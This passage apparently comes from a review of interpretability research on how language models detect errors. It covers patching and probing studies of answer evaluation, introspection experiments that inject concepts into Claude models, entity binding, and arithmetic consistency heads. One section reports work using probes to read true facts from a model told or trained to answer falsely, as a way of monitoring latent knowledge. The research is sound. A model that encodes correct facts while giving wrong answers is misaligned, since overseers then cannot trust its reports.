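To find out whether the network uses what the probes read, Kumaran and colleagues turned to activation patching. They measured how well Gemma separated right answers from wrong ones with

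$$d' = z(p_{\text{right}}) - z(p_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $p_{\text{right}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that it endorsed, and $z$ converts a share into a position on a normal curve. If Gemma endorsed both kinds equally often, $d'$ would be 0.

On 1,000 questions, $d'$ was 1.17. The researchers then replaced the input vectors for the answer's tokens with averages, which removed the information about which answer was being evaluated, and $d'$ fell to 0.09. When they restored the original vector at the line break in layer 30 of 62, $d'$ rose to 0.89, recovering 74% of the drop.

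Restoring the vectors at the last token of the answer worked completely in layer 15, and restoring those at the last token of the prompt worked completely in layer 35. This suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the place where the model gives its verdict. Probes could also predict the verdict from two positions shortly after the line break, but restoring the vectors there had no effect. The network can evidently contain information about a verdict at positions where it doesn't use that information to reach the verdict.

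Restoring the vector at the line break can supply the information needed for a verdict, but the network doesn't depend on that vector. When the researchers removed it by replacing it with an average, $d'$ changed by no more than 0.062 at any layer. The last token of the answer seems to carry much of the same information. In layer 27, removing that token's vector lowered $d'$ to 0.82, and removing both vectors lowered it to 0.31.

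The patch also doesn't prove that the line break contains a finished evaluation. The line break's vector might instead encode which answer the model gave, and later layers could then evaluate that answer. Kumaran and colleagues recognise this problem for the last token of the answer and prefer the line break because it isn't part of the answer. But attention heads can copy the answer's identity to the line break, so using the line break reduces the problem without removing it. The probe results make a finished evaluation more likely, since a simple linear probe could read the coming verdict from the vector.

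### Rejecting an answer without knowing a better one

The model could evaluate its answer by comparing two facts. It would recall the answer again and reject the written one if the two differed. It could also judge directly whether the question and the answer go together, as a person might recognise that a face doesn't belong to a name. Kumaran and colleagues favour the second explanation, and they liken the difference between the two to the difference between recall and recognition.

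The corrections give some support to this view. If Gemma usually rejected a wrong answer because it had recalled the right one, it should usually have been able to give the right one when asked, but it did so only about a third of the time. Most rejections therefore can't have depended on recalling the right answer, though Gemma might still have compared its answer with a different wrong one.

Gemma endorsed wrong answers less often when it hadn't written them. For 1,929 of the questions, GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers, and the researchers presented each as "the candidate's answer". Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those that were on the right topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of those from an unrelated field. It endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions.

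The questions weren't equally hard, so this isn't necessarily favouritism. Gemma's own wrong answers came only from questions it had failed, while GPT-4o's came from the whole set, including many questions that Gemma had answered correctly. When Gemma changed one of these answers, its new answer was right 83 to 89% of the time. In these cases, it could have recalled the right answer and compared it with the one it was given. A model may therefore make this comparison more often when it marks someone else's work, and least often when it made the mistake itself.

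Judging how well an answer fits its question is useful, but it doesn't ensure that a model's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a model answers separate questions about Ada Lovelace with 1815 for her birth, 1852 for her death, and 46 for her age at death. If it rates each answer as plausible for its own question, it will accept all three, even though they conflict. It would reject 46 only if it rated 46 as a poor answer to the question about her age, whether or not it had recalled the years. This kind of evaluation meets two of the three conditions for a check, because it responds to a possible error and changes what the model writes next. But it doesn't require access to a second fact, so it could miss a contradiction.

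### Disowning a word

A model can also evaluate what it has written by comparing it with what it was going to write. Lindsey tested this by showing Claude models a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and asking for the first word that came to mind. He then filled in the model's answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models typically called it an accident.

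The models could have reached this conclusion by rereading the sentence and inferring that "bread" was an unlikely response, or by using activity from before the word appeared, which encoded what they had been about to output. To distinguish these, Lindsey changed the earlier activity and left the text alone. He made a steering vector for "bread" from a prompt that asked the model to talk about bread, and added it to the activations on the painting sentence, before "bread" appeared.

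With the vector in place, Claude Opus 4.1 often said it had meant to say the word. It also invented reasons for having thought of bread, though in one example it withdrew its explanation as too strange. Adding a vector for a random other word didn't produce this effect, and neither did adding the right vector later, while the model read the question about whether it had meant to say the word. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, but many other Claude models showed it to some degree.

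Lindsey concludes that the models compare the word with their earlier intentions. Adding "bread" may instead have changed how the model understood the sentence. If the model now connected the painting with bread, it would judge "bread" a reasonable response even if it worked everything out afresh. Lindsey tested whether the model could still repeat the sentence accurately, to check that the vector hadn't overwritten the text. That makes this explanation less likely, but a model can repeat a sentence correctly and still have the wrong associations with it. Lindsey allows that the model may consult something between the raw text and a fully formed intention.

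This process is closer to a check than recognising a name is. It apparently compares what the model wrote with what it intended to write, and the result changes what the model says about its own output. Because the comparison is with an intention rather than a fact about the world, the process can detect that a word came from somewhere else, but not that the model's intended answer was wrong. If the correct age is 36 but the model intended to write 46 and did so, the process would find no mismatch. If someone filled in 36 instead, the same process might lead the model to disown the correct answer.

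### Looking for the circuit

Lindsey infers that a circuit for this behaviour must exist, but he didn't trace it. He suggests that it might use the concordance heads that Kamath and colleagues found, which attend from "yellow" to "banana" because the two fit together. These heads could in principle also attend from a written word to an earlier position that encodes the intended word.

The way an attention head computes its score makes this plausible. If $x$ is the vector at the current position and $y$ the vector at an earlier one, then, leaving out constants and the effect of distance,

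$$\text{score} = x^{\top} W y$$

where $W$ is a matrix that the head has learned. Take a simplified network in which the first number in each vector stands for bread and the second for paintings, and $W$ leaves vectors unchanged. The written word "bread" is (1, 0). If the model had intended to say something about paintings, the earlier vector is (0, 1) and the score is 0. If it had intended to say "bread", the earlier vector is also (1, 0) and the score is 1. The head will attend more to the earlier position when the word and the intention match, and what it copies from there can tell later layers that they did.

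If $W$ reverses the sign of every number, the scores become 0 for the mismatch and −1 for the match, so the head attends more when the two differ. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in the real heads, where the eigenvalues of $W$, which describe how it stretches or reverses vectors, were mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads. This suggests that the heads detect similarity in a fairly general way and might work for more than colours and sums. But Kamath and colleagues tested them on claims in yes-or-no questions, not on words that someone had filled in for the model.

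*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), a later study, gives more evidence of where the intention might be. It told a model to answer a question and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. When the prompt left the topic open and the inserted beginning was about a specific topic, the model correctly reported the interference. The experimenters then replaced the stored information that attention heads read from the user's message with information from a prompt that had asked for that topic. This made the model less likely to report interference, even though the activations on the answer itself were unchanged. Using the same method to create a mismatch made the model report interference when there had been none.

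The study interprets this as a comparison between the response and an intention stored at the positions of the user's message. But those positions also encode what the user asked for. After the replacement, the model could read a request for the topic that the answer discussed, so it might only have judged that the answer fitted the request. That would be more like Gemma's evaluation of its trivia answers than a comparison with an earlier intention.

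This kind of replacement shows which positions matter but not which heads read them. The concordance heads are still candidates for detecting unintended words, but neither the introspection study nor this patching result confirms that they do.

Even if they do, the same heads might not help with other kinds of error. Lindsey also added concepts to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Detection worked best when the concept was added about two-thirds of the way through the network, while the vectors that made the model accept "bread" worked best just past halfway. Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation is that the model has several narrow circuits, not one that monitors everything.

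In one of these trials, the researchers injected the concept of amphitheatres. The model first reported detecting nothing, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence where the word made no sense. It broke off to write that this was odd and that it had detected an injected thought after all. The concept had been in its activations from the start, but the model reported it only after the word appeared in the text.

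## Does a model keep one record for each entity in a text?

A model can compare two facts about a person only if it links both of them to that person. If it kept all its facts about each person in one record, a component could check that record for contradictions. Researchers mostly study this with people and objects they introduce in the prompt, because they can then control every fact.

### Linking people to cities

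In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA 30B short prompts about where people live. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, the model has to recall that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand and link Thailand to Bob, not to Alice. Researchers call this linking binding. The link exists only in the prompt, so the model can't retrieve it from its weights.

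They found that the model marks the two members of each pair with matching tags, called binding vectors. If $e$ is a person, $a$ is a country and $k$ is the number of the pair, then

$$Z_E = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_A = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $Z_E$ and $Z_A$ are the activations at the person's name and at the country's name. The $f$ vectors encode which person or country is named, and the $b$ vectors are the tags. When a question mentions Alice, the model searches for the country whose tag is paired with hers.

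If this is right, swapping the tags should swap the answers without any change to the text. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples. They then added this difference to the activations at "France" and subtracted it from those at "Thailand".

To see why the answers change, suppose that each tag is a single number, 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second, and that the model multiplies two tags to check whether they match. The middle columns of the table use these invented numbers. The last column gives the real accuracies for questions about the first and second person, where an answer counts as right if it fits the original text.

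| Tags swapped | Alice and France | Alice and Thailand | Alice's city | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 | Paris | 99%, 100% |
| The countries' | −1 | 1 | Bangkok | 0%, 3% |
| The people's | −1 | 1 | Bangkok | 0%, 1% |
| Both | 1 | −1 | Paris | 97%, 99% |

Swapping one set of tags made nearly every answer wrong, and swapping both sets made the answers right again. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

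The tags also work across topics to some extent. On a task with three people and three countries, tags estimated from prompts about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for tags from the same task and 31% for random vectors. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which a model linked the facts in a different way.

Matching tags is a kind of comparison, and Feng and Steinhardt suspect that attention heads carry it out. It identifies which facts belong to Alice, which a consistency check would require, but it doesn't determine whether those facts agree. If one sentence put Alice in France and another put her in Japan, both countries could match her tag.

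The tags don't bring Alice's facts together in one place either. The vector at "Alice" can't encode her country, because the country comes later in the text. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that this vector can still work as an address that a later vector links to the country. So the model has something closer to separate facts with matching tags than a single record for each person.

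### Looking up the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this process through to the answer in Llama 3 70B. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. In what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback, the model first identifies which drink in the story answers the question, here the second, and then retrieves the name of that drink.

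To separate the two steps, they ran the model on another story, with the characters and objects in the opposite order and with different drinks. The right answer there was "tea", the first drink in that story. They inserted the vector from the last token of this run into the original run, one layer at a time.

When the researchers replaced the vector in layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". That was wrong for both stories, but it was the first drink in the original one. The vector must have encoded something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. When they replaced the vector after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the vector encoded the drink itself. They tested 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model answered correctly without intervention.

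The model also kept the two characters' knowledge separate. If neither could see what the other was doing, the right answer to a question about what Bob believed about the cup was "unknown". When a sentence added that Bob could see Carla's actions, the model seemed to retrieve information about her while processing the question and use it to work out what Bob knew. A consistency check would also need to keep the characters' beliefs separate, because they can conflict without the text contradicting itself.

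*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) finds that looking facts up by position becomes unreliable for people in the middle of a long list, and describes two other methods that models use. A model can look for the group of words that contains the person's name. It can also use a pointer to the answer itself, but it must have retrieved that pointer earlier, and the pointer works only if the answer appears in the text. For Alice, the three methods would look for the first country, the country mentioned with Alice, and "France", respectively.

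A model that uses several retrieval methods might get two different answers to the same question. It could then add up the support for each answer without comparing the answers, as it could with its redundant routes for recall.

A full record would also have to keep different relationships apart. *Slot Machines* (2026) examines cases where one word has two links, such as food that Alice prepares and Bob eats. Open models had difficulty encoding both links at that word, while frontier models did better. Frontier models might use separate "slots" within one vector, or they might store one link at a neighbouring word, in which case even the facts about one portion of food aren't all in one place.

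### Reading the facts from the model's activations

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used binding to decode whole statements from a model's activations. They studied Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each passage gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people.

They first trained simple probes to recognise names, countries, occupations and foods. They then needed to locate the tags that mark which of these belong together. They moved the two people's tags to the midpoint between them and did the same with the countries' tags, so that the model could only guess who lived where. Next, they calculated which pairs of small changes, one to a person's vector and one to a country's, would make the right answer more likely again. Changing only the 50 most important of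 the vectors' 5,120 dimensions was enough to swap one person's tag with another's.

With this information, they could match each country, occupation and food to the person whose tag fitted it best. They compared the resulting list of facts $A$ with the true list $B$ using the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If five of the six facts in a list are right, that list and the correct list of six share five facts out of seven different ones, so the index is 0.71. A perfect list scores 1.

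The researchers then made the model give wrong answers. In one test, they put "Always answer the opposite" before the passage. In another, they trained the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish passages. The table gives the Jaccard index for the model's answers and for the facts the researchers decoded.

| Passage and condition | Model's answers | Decoded facts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences, normal | 1.00 | 0.99 |
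| Simple sentences, told to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| English stories, normal | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| English stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, normal | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Spanish stories, trained to answer incorrectly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The decoded facts were much more accurate than the answers whenever the researchers interfered, but in the last condition the probes decoded all six facts correctly for only 9% of the passages.

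These results show that a model can encode the right facts and still give a wrong answer. They are weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes, because the researchers had told or trained the model to answer incorrectly, so correcting the answer would have gone against its instructions or training.

The third test involved a more natural error, gender bias. A passage might say that a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. When asked about the CEO's gender, the model tended to follow the stereotype. The tags were less biased than the answers, but still biased. Feng and colleagues conclude that the stereotype affects both how the model links the facts and how it uses them afterwards. A check that relied on those links could therefore compare the wrong facts.

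The method also can't show whether the model itself combines the facts. The probes find a country at one word and a person at another, and the researchers' program matches them. If a text put Ann in both France and Italy, the program would match each country to Ann separately and could list both facts, whether or not the model had detected the contradiction. The tags were harder to tell apart with three people, so the method may not work well on more complicated texts.

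### Keeping track of changes

Facts can also change during a text. Li, Nye and Andreas studied this in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), using descriptions of beakers of coloured liquid. A passage might say that the third beaker holds four units of blue liquid and later that someone drains two of them. They trained a probe on BART and T5, two older language models, to read each beaker's final contents from the models' internal representations of the words that described its initial contents.

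This looks like a record that the model keeps in one place and updates. Such an update is possible because the probed part of BART and T5 reads text in both directions, so a later instruction to drain the beaker can affect the vectors at the earlier description, which can't happen in a model that reads only from left to right. The probe also had to assign exactly one final state to each beaker, so it couldn't have shown that a model encoded two incompatible states.

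Later studies examined models that read from left to right. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) cites Kim and Schuster (2023) among several studies that found these models could track entities, but not consistently.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) looked for an up-to-date record in Llama 3.1 70B, using prompts about seven boxes with up to three objects in each. Probes couldn't consistently read the current contents of all the boxes from the vector at the last token. The model seemed to collect the information it needed only at that token, once it was clear which box the question was about.

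A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since the model might encode it in a form the probe can't read. However, the rebinding study reaches a similar conclusion about Gemma and Llama models. Suppose box R contains a rabbit, box S contains a sock, and someone swaps the contents. In this account, the model waits until a question mentions box R, then changes the tag it uses for that box and uses the new tag to find the sock. A model with a complete record would update both boxes as soon as it read about the swap.

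Such a model could miss a contradiction because no question required it to put the two facts together. If a text gives Ann two home cities, a question about where she lives might lead the model to retrieve both, but a question about Bob probably wouldn't.

### When Ann lives in Paris and then in Rome

Suppose a text says Ann lives in Paris and, a few lines later, that she lives in Rome. The model can't overwrite its vectors for the first statement, because they are complete before it reaches the second. At later positions, it could ignore Paris, use both cities, or detect that they conflict.

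Research on binding suggests that both cities could remain linked to Ann. Feng and colleagues found that different mentions of the same person share a binding vector. If Paris and Rome both matched Ann's vector equally well, an attention head that relied only on these vectors would split its attention equally between the two cities. The model's answer would then depend on something else, such as which city was mentioned last.

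The closest test is in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026), which includes 200 prompts in which a second statement corrects the first. For example, a prompt might read "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday. To confirm, the meeting is on". The prompts cover ten kinds of fact, including the city where someone lives.

Any mention of Thursday might make the model more likely to say it again. To allow for this, Ding used a control prompt in which the first sentence said that a dinner, not the meeting, was on Thursday. If $M$ is the log-probability of the old value minus that of the new one, the remaining influence of the old value is

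$$R = M_{\text{corrected}} - M_{\text{control}}$$

A positive $R$ means the corrected statement still draws the model towards the old value. $R$ was positive in eight of nine models, ranging from about 0.6 to 2.3 in those eight.

In Llama 3.1 70B, $R$ was 1.88. If the odds of Paris against Rome were 1 to 99 in the control prompt, this $R$ would multiply them by about 6.6 and raise the probability of Paris from 1% to about 6%. The model would still usually answer "Rome". Ding writes in the discussion that eight of the nine models "still prefer" the old value, but $R$ shows only that the old value still has some influence.

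The exception was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where $R$ was −2.23. The old value was much less likely after a correction than when it was mentioned in connection with something else. The model's base version had an $R$ of 1.35, so post-training probably made the difference. Post-training doesn't always have this effect, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still had an $R$ of 1.79. Even Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needn't have compared the two values, because the word "Correction" already indicates which statement to reject.

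Ding also blocked attention between parts of the prompt to find out how the old value reached the answer. In six models, stopping the answer from attending to the old statement didn't help. The influence largely disappeared only when no later position could attend to that statement. So the old value must have reached the answer through positions after the first statement, possibly including the correction. At those positions, the model may have had both values available, as a check would require. But the information those positions passed on made the old value more likely, whereas a successful check would have made it less likely.

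In the other three models, including Llama 3.1 70B, the answer drew directly, at least in part, on the old statement. The same study found a similar effect in grammar. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", "the deer" at first seems to be what the man hunted, until "ran" rules this out. Across 22 models, this ruled-out reading still affected the structure of the next sentence about three quarters as much as a reading the text never ruled out. In the two largest models Ding tested with patching, replacing the vectors at "the deer" removed nearly all of this effect, so the models were still using the earlier interpretation stored there.

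Contradictions in ordinary texts are rarely labelled. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*) tested seven models on 5,781 examples, including implicit conflicts that take several steps of reasoning to find. They report that the models had a "latent awareness" of the conflicts but resolved them poorly, partly because they consistently favoured whichever evidence came first. If the models had used this awareness to weigh the two statements, the order of the evidence should have mattered less.

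*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) also found that early information has an advantage. In all 39 models it tested, old values interfered with retrieving new ones more than new values interfered with retrieving old ones. More than 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty, though the models may still have had an internal signal of it that didn't reach the answer. However, Feng and Steinhardt found that LLaMA 30B slightly favoured countries that they had moved to later positions, whichever person the countries belonged to.

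None of these studies shows how a model handles the two statements about Ann. Ding's results suggest that a model keeps information about both cities, but Ding didn't test for a signal of conflict or use unlabeled contradictions. Yang and colleagues report such a signal, but not that it determines which statement a model accepts. The example is also ambiguous, because Ann could have moved from Paris to Rome. A model that answers "Rome" may have treated the second sentence as an update, without registering any conflict. A text that gave first Paris and then Rome as her birthplace would avoid this ambiguity, because she can have only one birthplace.

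## Is a fact available early enough to be checked?

Each layer of a language model can use only what earlier layers have produced. So even a model that links two facts to the right person can't compare them unless both are available when the component that compares them runs. The most direct evidence that this causes missed errors comes from simple arithmetic.

### Judging a worked sum

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models arithmetic problems with worked solutions. In one problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution reads "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples". The prompt ends with "The above reasoning is", and the model has to complete it with a word such as "valid" or "invalid".

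The researchers put a wrong number in the equation, in the final sentence, or in both. They paired each faulty solution with a correct one and counted the pair as right only if the model judged both correctly. A model that always answered "valid" would score 0%, and one that guessed at random would score 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Wrong number in the equation only | Same wrong number in both places |
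|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 61% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 88% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 3.8 billion | 90% | 41% |

When only the final sentence was wrong, every score was within two points of the score for a wrong equation. But when the solution read "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", all four models failed on most pairs, even though they always gave the right answer when they completed the equation themselves. Qwen-2.5-Math was the best at catching a single wrong number and the worst at catching a repeated one. The models seem to have compared the two written numbers with each other and ignored the sum.

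### Heads that match digits

To find the components responsible, Bertolazzi and colleagues needed to know how much each connection in the network affected the verdict. Patching every connection separately would take far too many runs, so they estimated the effects with

$$\text{effect} \approx (z_{\text{faulty}} - z_{\text{correct}}) \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial z}$$

Here $z$ is an activation, measured when the model runs on the faulty solution and again on the correct one, and $P$ measures how strongly the model favours "invalid" over "valid". The derivative gives the change in $P$ per unit change in $z$, for small changes. If an activation is 2 units higher on the faulty solution than on the correct one and the derivative is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change, so it can be badly wrong for large changes.

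For each wording of the problem, 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce the model's preference for one verdict over the other. Most were in the middle layers, at the position of Jane's final number. They included attention heads that the researchers call consistency heads.

Qwen-2.5-1.5B splits 13 into the tokens "1" and "3". One of its consistency heads, in layer 12, links a digit of Jane's total to the digit in the same place in the equation if they match. All the numbers were between 10 and 19, so only the second digits could differ. When the equation has 13 and the final sentence has 16, the head links the two 1s but not the 3 and the 6. When both have 13 or both have 16, it links both pairs of digits. Other heads attend when the digits differ, much like the discordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

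The researchers then took solutions with the repeated error and replaced the attention patterns of two to six consistency heads with patterns from solutions where only the equation was wrong. All four models became much better at rejecting the repeated error. But the researchers also multiplied the patterns by more than three, so the experiment shows that the heads can control the verdict, but it doesn't show how much they contribute at normal strength.

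By the definition used here, this is a check. But the heads compare one written number with another, and neither has to be right.

### The right sum arrives after the comparison

Models may fail to compare the written numbers with the sum they can work out for themselves because that sum becomes available too late. Bertolazzi and colleagues trained linear probes to read the correct sum from the residual stream while a model processed a repeated error. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers, whereas the consistency heads the researchers had identified were in layers 12 and 13.

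When this 28-layer model processes "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", it predicts the next digit at the "1" of the first 16. By about layer 22, the vector at that position encodes the correct answer, 3, but the next token in the text is "6".

When the model reaches the "6" of the second 16, the heads in layers 12 and 13 attend to the earlier digits. They can read the written "6", which is available from the bottom layer, but not the 3, which isn't yet available at the "1" in the layers they read from. The two written 6s match, so the heads detect no conflict and the model answers "valid".

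The model could still have caught the error. The architecture allows a head in layer 24 to read the 3 and compare it with what was written, either at the second "6" or at any of the several tokens between it and the verdict. So the order of the layers explains why these particular heads miss the error, but not why training didn't also produce heads in later layers that compare the numbers.

To test whether timing was the problem, the researchers took the layer-22 vector from the "1" and added it to the layer-1 vector at the "6" that follows it. This put information about the right sum where the consistency heads could use it. Accuracy on repeated errors rose about 81 points, from 12% to over 90%, and accuracy on solutions with only a wrong equation didn't fall much.

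That is a large effect from a single change, but the experimenters supplied the right digit at the position of the wrong one. The model's representation of the first 16 may then have partly resembled that of a 13, turning a repeated error into the kind of mismatch the heads already detect. The result supports the timing explanation, but it doesn't show that the model would have made the comparison if it had worked out the sum earlier.

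Results from the other models only partly fit the timing explanation. The same kind of intervention improved Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3-Mini considerably, but Llama only modestly, which Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of their approach. Probes could read the correct sum most easily from the middle layers of Phi-3-Mini, which also detected the most repeated errors, as the timing explanation predicts. But probes also had moderate success in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math, which detected the fewest.

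The study covers only sums of two single-digit numbers in small models. Its method for finding circuits is approximate and may have missed important connections. The researchers also searched for circuits only on pairs that the models had judged correctly, so they would have missed a different process that usually fails.

### Evidence from other models

No direct replication in larger models seems to have been published. The closest work is on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Kamath and colleagues found heads that help confirm a stated sum but no clear sign that the model calculates the sum before matching it. This suggests that matching without recalculating isn't confined to very small models, but they didn't test a repeated error.

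Other studies measure when errors become detectable inside a network. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes to tell whether a model's calculations were right at intermediate steps of its written reasoning. The probes' accuracy was at or barely above chance until about layer 15, then rose sharply to 80 to 90% in the final layers. Probes trained on plain sums also worked on school maths problems, with up to 85% accuracy. A comparison in layer 12 can't use an error signal that only appears around layer 15 or later, unless the model writes something down first.

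*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined mistakes in choosing between plus and minus in five models, including Llama 3.3 70B. Only 26 of 703 confirmed errors (3.7%) were committed early in the network. The study also found a similar late pattern in 51 errors that Mistral Large (675 billion parameters) made on a determinant problem, but it didn't apply the confirmation rule or intervene on this model's activations. These results show when a wrong answer forms, not how a model checks one. They do suggest a second problem besides facts arriving late, because the wrong answer itself often forms late and leaves few layers to reject it before the model writes it.

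### Using one recalled fact to find another

If the facts aren't in the text, the model has to recall them early enough for a later computation to compare them. Two-hop questions test whether a model can recall one fact early enough to use it in a second step, though that step is a lookup instead of a comparison.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two steps separately in Llama 2, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first step, they measured whether the vector at the end of the song title encoded the singer, Stevie Wonder, more strongly than when they changed the title to "Thriller". At the best layer, it did for 71% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model, 72% in the 13-billion model and 78% in the 70-billion model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

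They then tested whether the model used what it had recalled. If $R(x)$ is the strength with which the vector $x$ encodes Stevie Wonder, they changed the vector to

$$\hat{x} = x + \alpha \nabla_x R(x)$$

where the gradient $\nabla_x R(x)$ points in the direction that increases $R$ fastest and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. If the model uses the singer to find the mother, strengthening "Stevie Wonder" should move its answer towards the one it gives to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did so for 64% of prompts in the smallest model, 65% in the middle one and 61% in the largest. Larger models were better at identifying the singer, but no better at using him to find the mother.

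These percentages show how often the answer moved in the right direction, not how far it moved. Yang and colleagues followed only one route through the network, so they may have underestimated how often models complete both steps. Results varied a lot by type of question. When the prompt asked for the president of a country identified by its national anthem, the second step worked in more than 80% of cases at every model size.

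In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) measured when each result appears for prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To see what a vector encoded, they inserted it into a separate prompt that makes the model describe an entity, and looked for the right name in the description.

On average, when the 40-layer Llama 2 13B answered correctly, "John Lennon" first became readable at the word "Imagine" around layer 8, and "Yoko Ono" at the last word around layer 17. When an MLP layer made her name the leading prediction, it did so around layer 33. That seems to leave about 16 layers between the answer becoming readable and becoming the leading prediction, which would be plenty of time for a check. However, the method for reading the vectors runs them through the model's layers again. A vector that encoded only "Lennon" and "spouse" might produce "Yoko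 Ono" in that second run, so the answer may appear later than these averages suggest.

### Moving a late result to an earlier layer

Biran and colleagues also collected questions that models got wrong even though they could answer each half separately. They suspected that the model was identifying John Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer held the facts needed to find his wife. In four of the six models, the intermediate name became readable up to three layers later on failed questions than on successful ones. In the other two it became readable slightly earlier, so a delay at this step can't explain every failure.

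They then used a method they call back-patching, in which they recorded a vector from a later layer and ran the same prompt again with that vector inserted into an earlier layer at the same position. If the layer-20 vector at "Imagine" encodes John Lennon, inserting it at layer 5 lets layers 5 to 19 process it. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

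This shows that many of the models contained everything needed to answer the question but didn't combine it in one pass. But a failure counted as corrected if any combination of layers worked. A 40-layer network has 780 combinations at each position, so some of the corrections may be cases where almost any disturbance would have turned a nearly right answer into a right one. Biran and colleagues present the method as a way to analyse models rather than to answer questions, because they had to know the right answer to recognise a successful combination.

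### Why the upper layers can't repeat the lookup

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a possible reason by training an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. The model learned every individual fact and some two-hop combinations. It could then answer new two-hop questions only if the second fact had appeared in one of those combinations. If it had seen the second fact only on its own, it failed, however long the training lasted.

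When this model recalled a single fact, the lower layers found the answer by layer 5, and the layers above mostly just converted it into an output. A single matrix could approximate what the upper layers did almost perfectly, so they had never needed to learn how to look up those facts. In a two-hop question, the first answer appeared at about layer 5, so the second lookup had to happen in the layers above, which couldn't do it. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on the same facts as internal vectors, without any new combinations, the model improved substantially on the questions it had been failing.

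*DiscoLoop* (2026) calls the same problem depth-local storage, because a fact learned in the early layers is unavailable where the second lookup happens. A check could have this problem too. Suppose a late layer receives 46 as a candidate for Ada Lovelace's age at death. If only early layers can recall her birth and death years, and they haven't already done so, the late layer has nothing to compare 46 with.

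But the two-hop results probably exaggerate the difficulty in her case. Her name is in the question, and early MLP layers add many attributes to a subject's vector at once, so the model could recall both years there before the candidate age appears. The spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is harder to recall because the model must identify the performer before it can look up the spouse. A contradiction involving someone the question doesn't name would be harder to catch for the same reason.

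### Two-hop questions since 2024

Two-hop recall is hard to test fairly because a model may have seen the combined fact in its training text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided this by training Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on made-up facts. The models did well at combining two made-up facts when they could write out their reasoning, but couldn't combine them without it. Even without writing out the steps, they could sometimes combine a made-up fact with a real one they already knew. So they had some ability to do both steps internally, but learning two facts from separate examples wasn't enough to let them combine those facts internally.

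*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a more surprising failure, because all the necessary facts were in the prompt. The prompt gave three people's birth years and stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The models had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Even after training on a trillion tokens, transformers with 8 billion parameters got only about 50% right, where guessing would give 33%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the improvement over guessing. Other wordings and several alternative architectures didn't help much.

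Neither study tests today's largest models. By swapping "spider" for "ant" in Claude models, Gurnee and colleagues showed that more capable systems answer many two-hop questions through an intermediate result. It is unclear how often such models still fail when they know both facts.

### What changes when the model writes a step down

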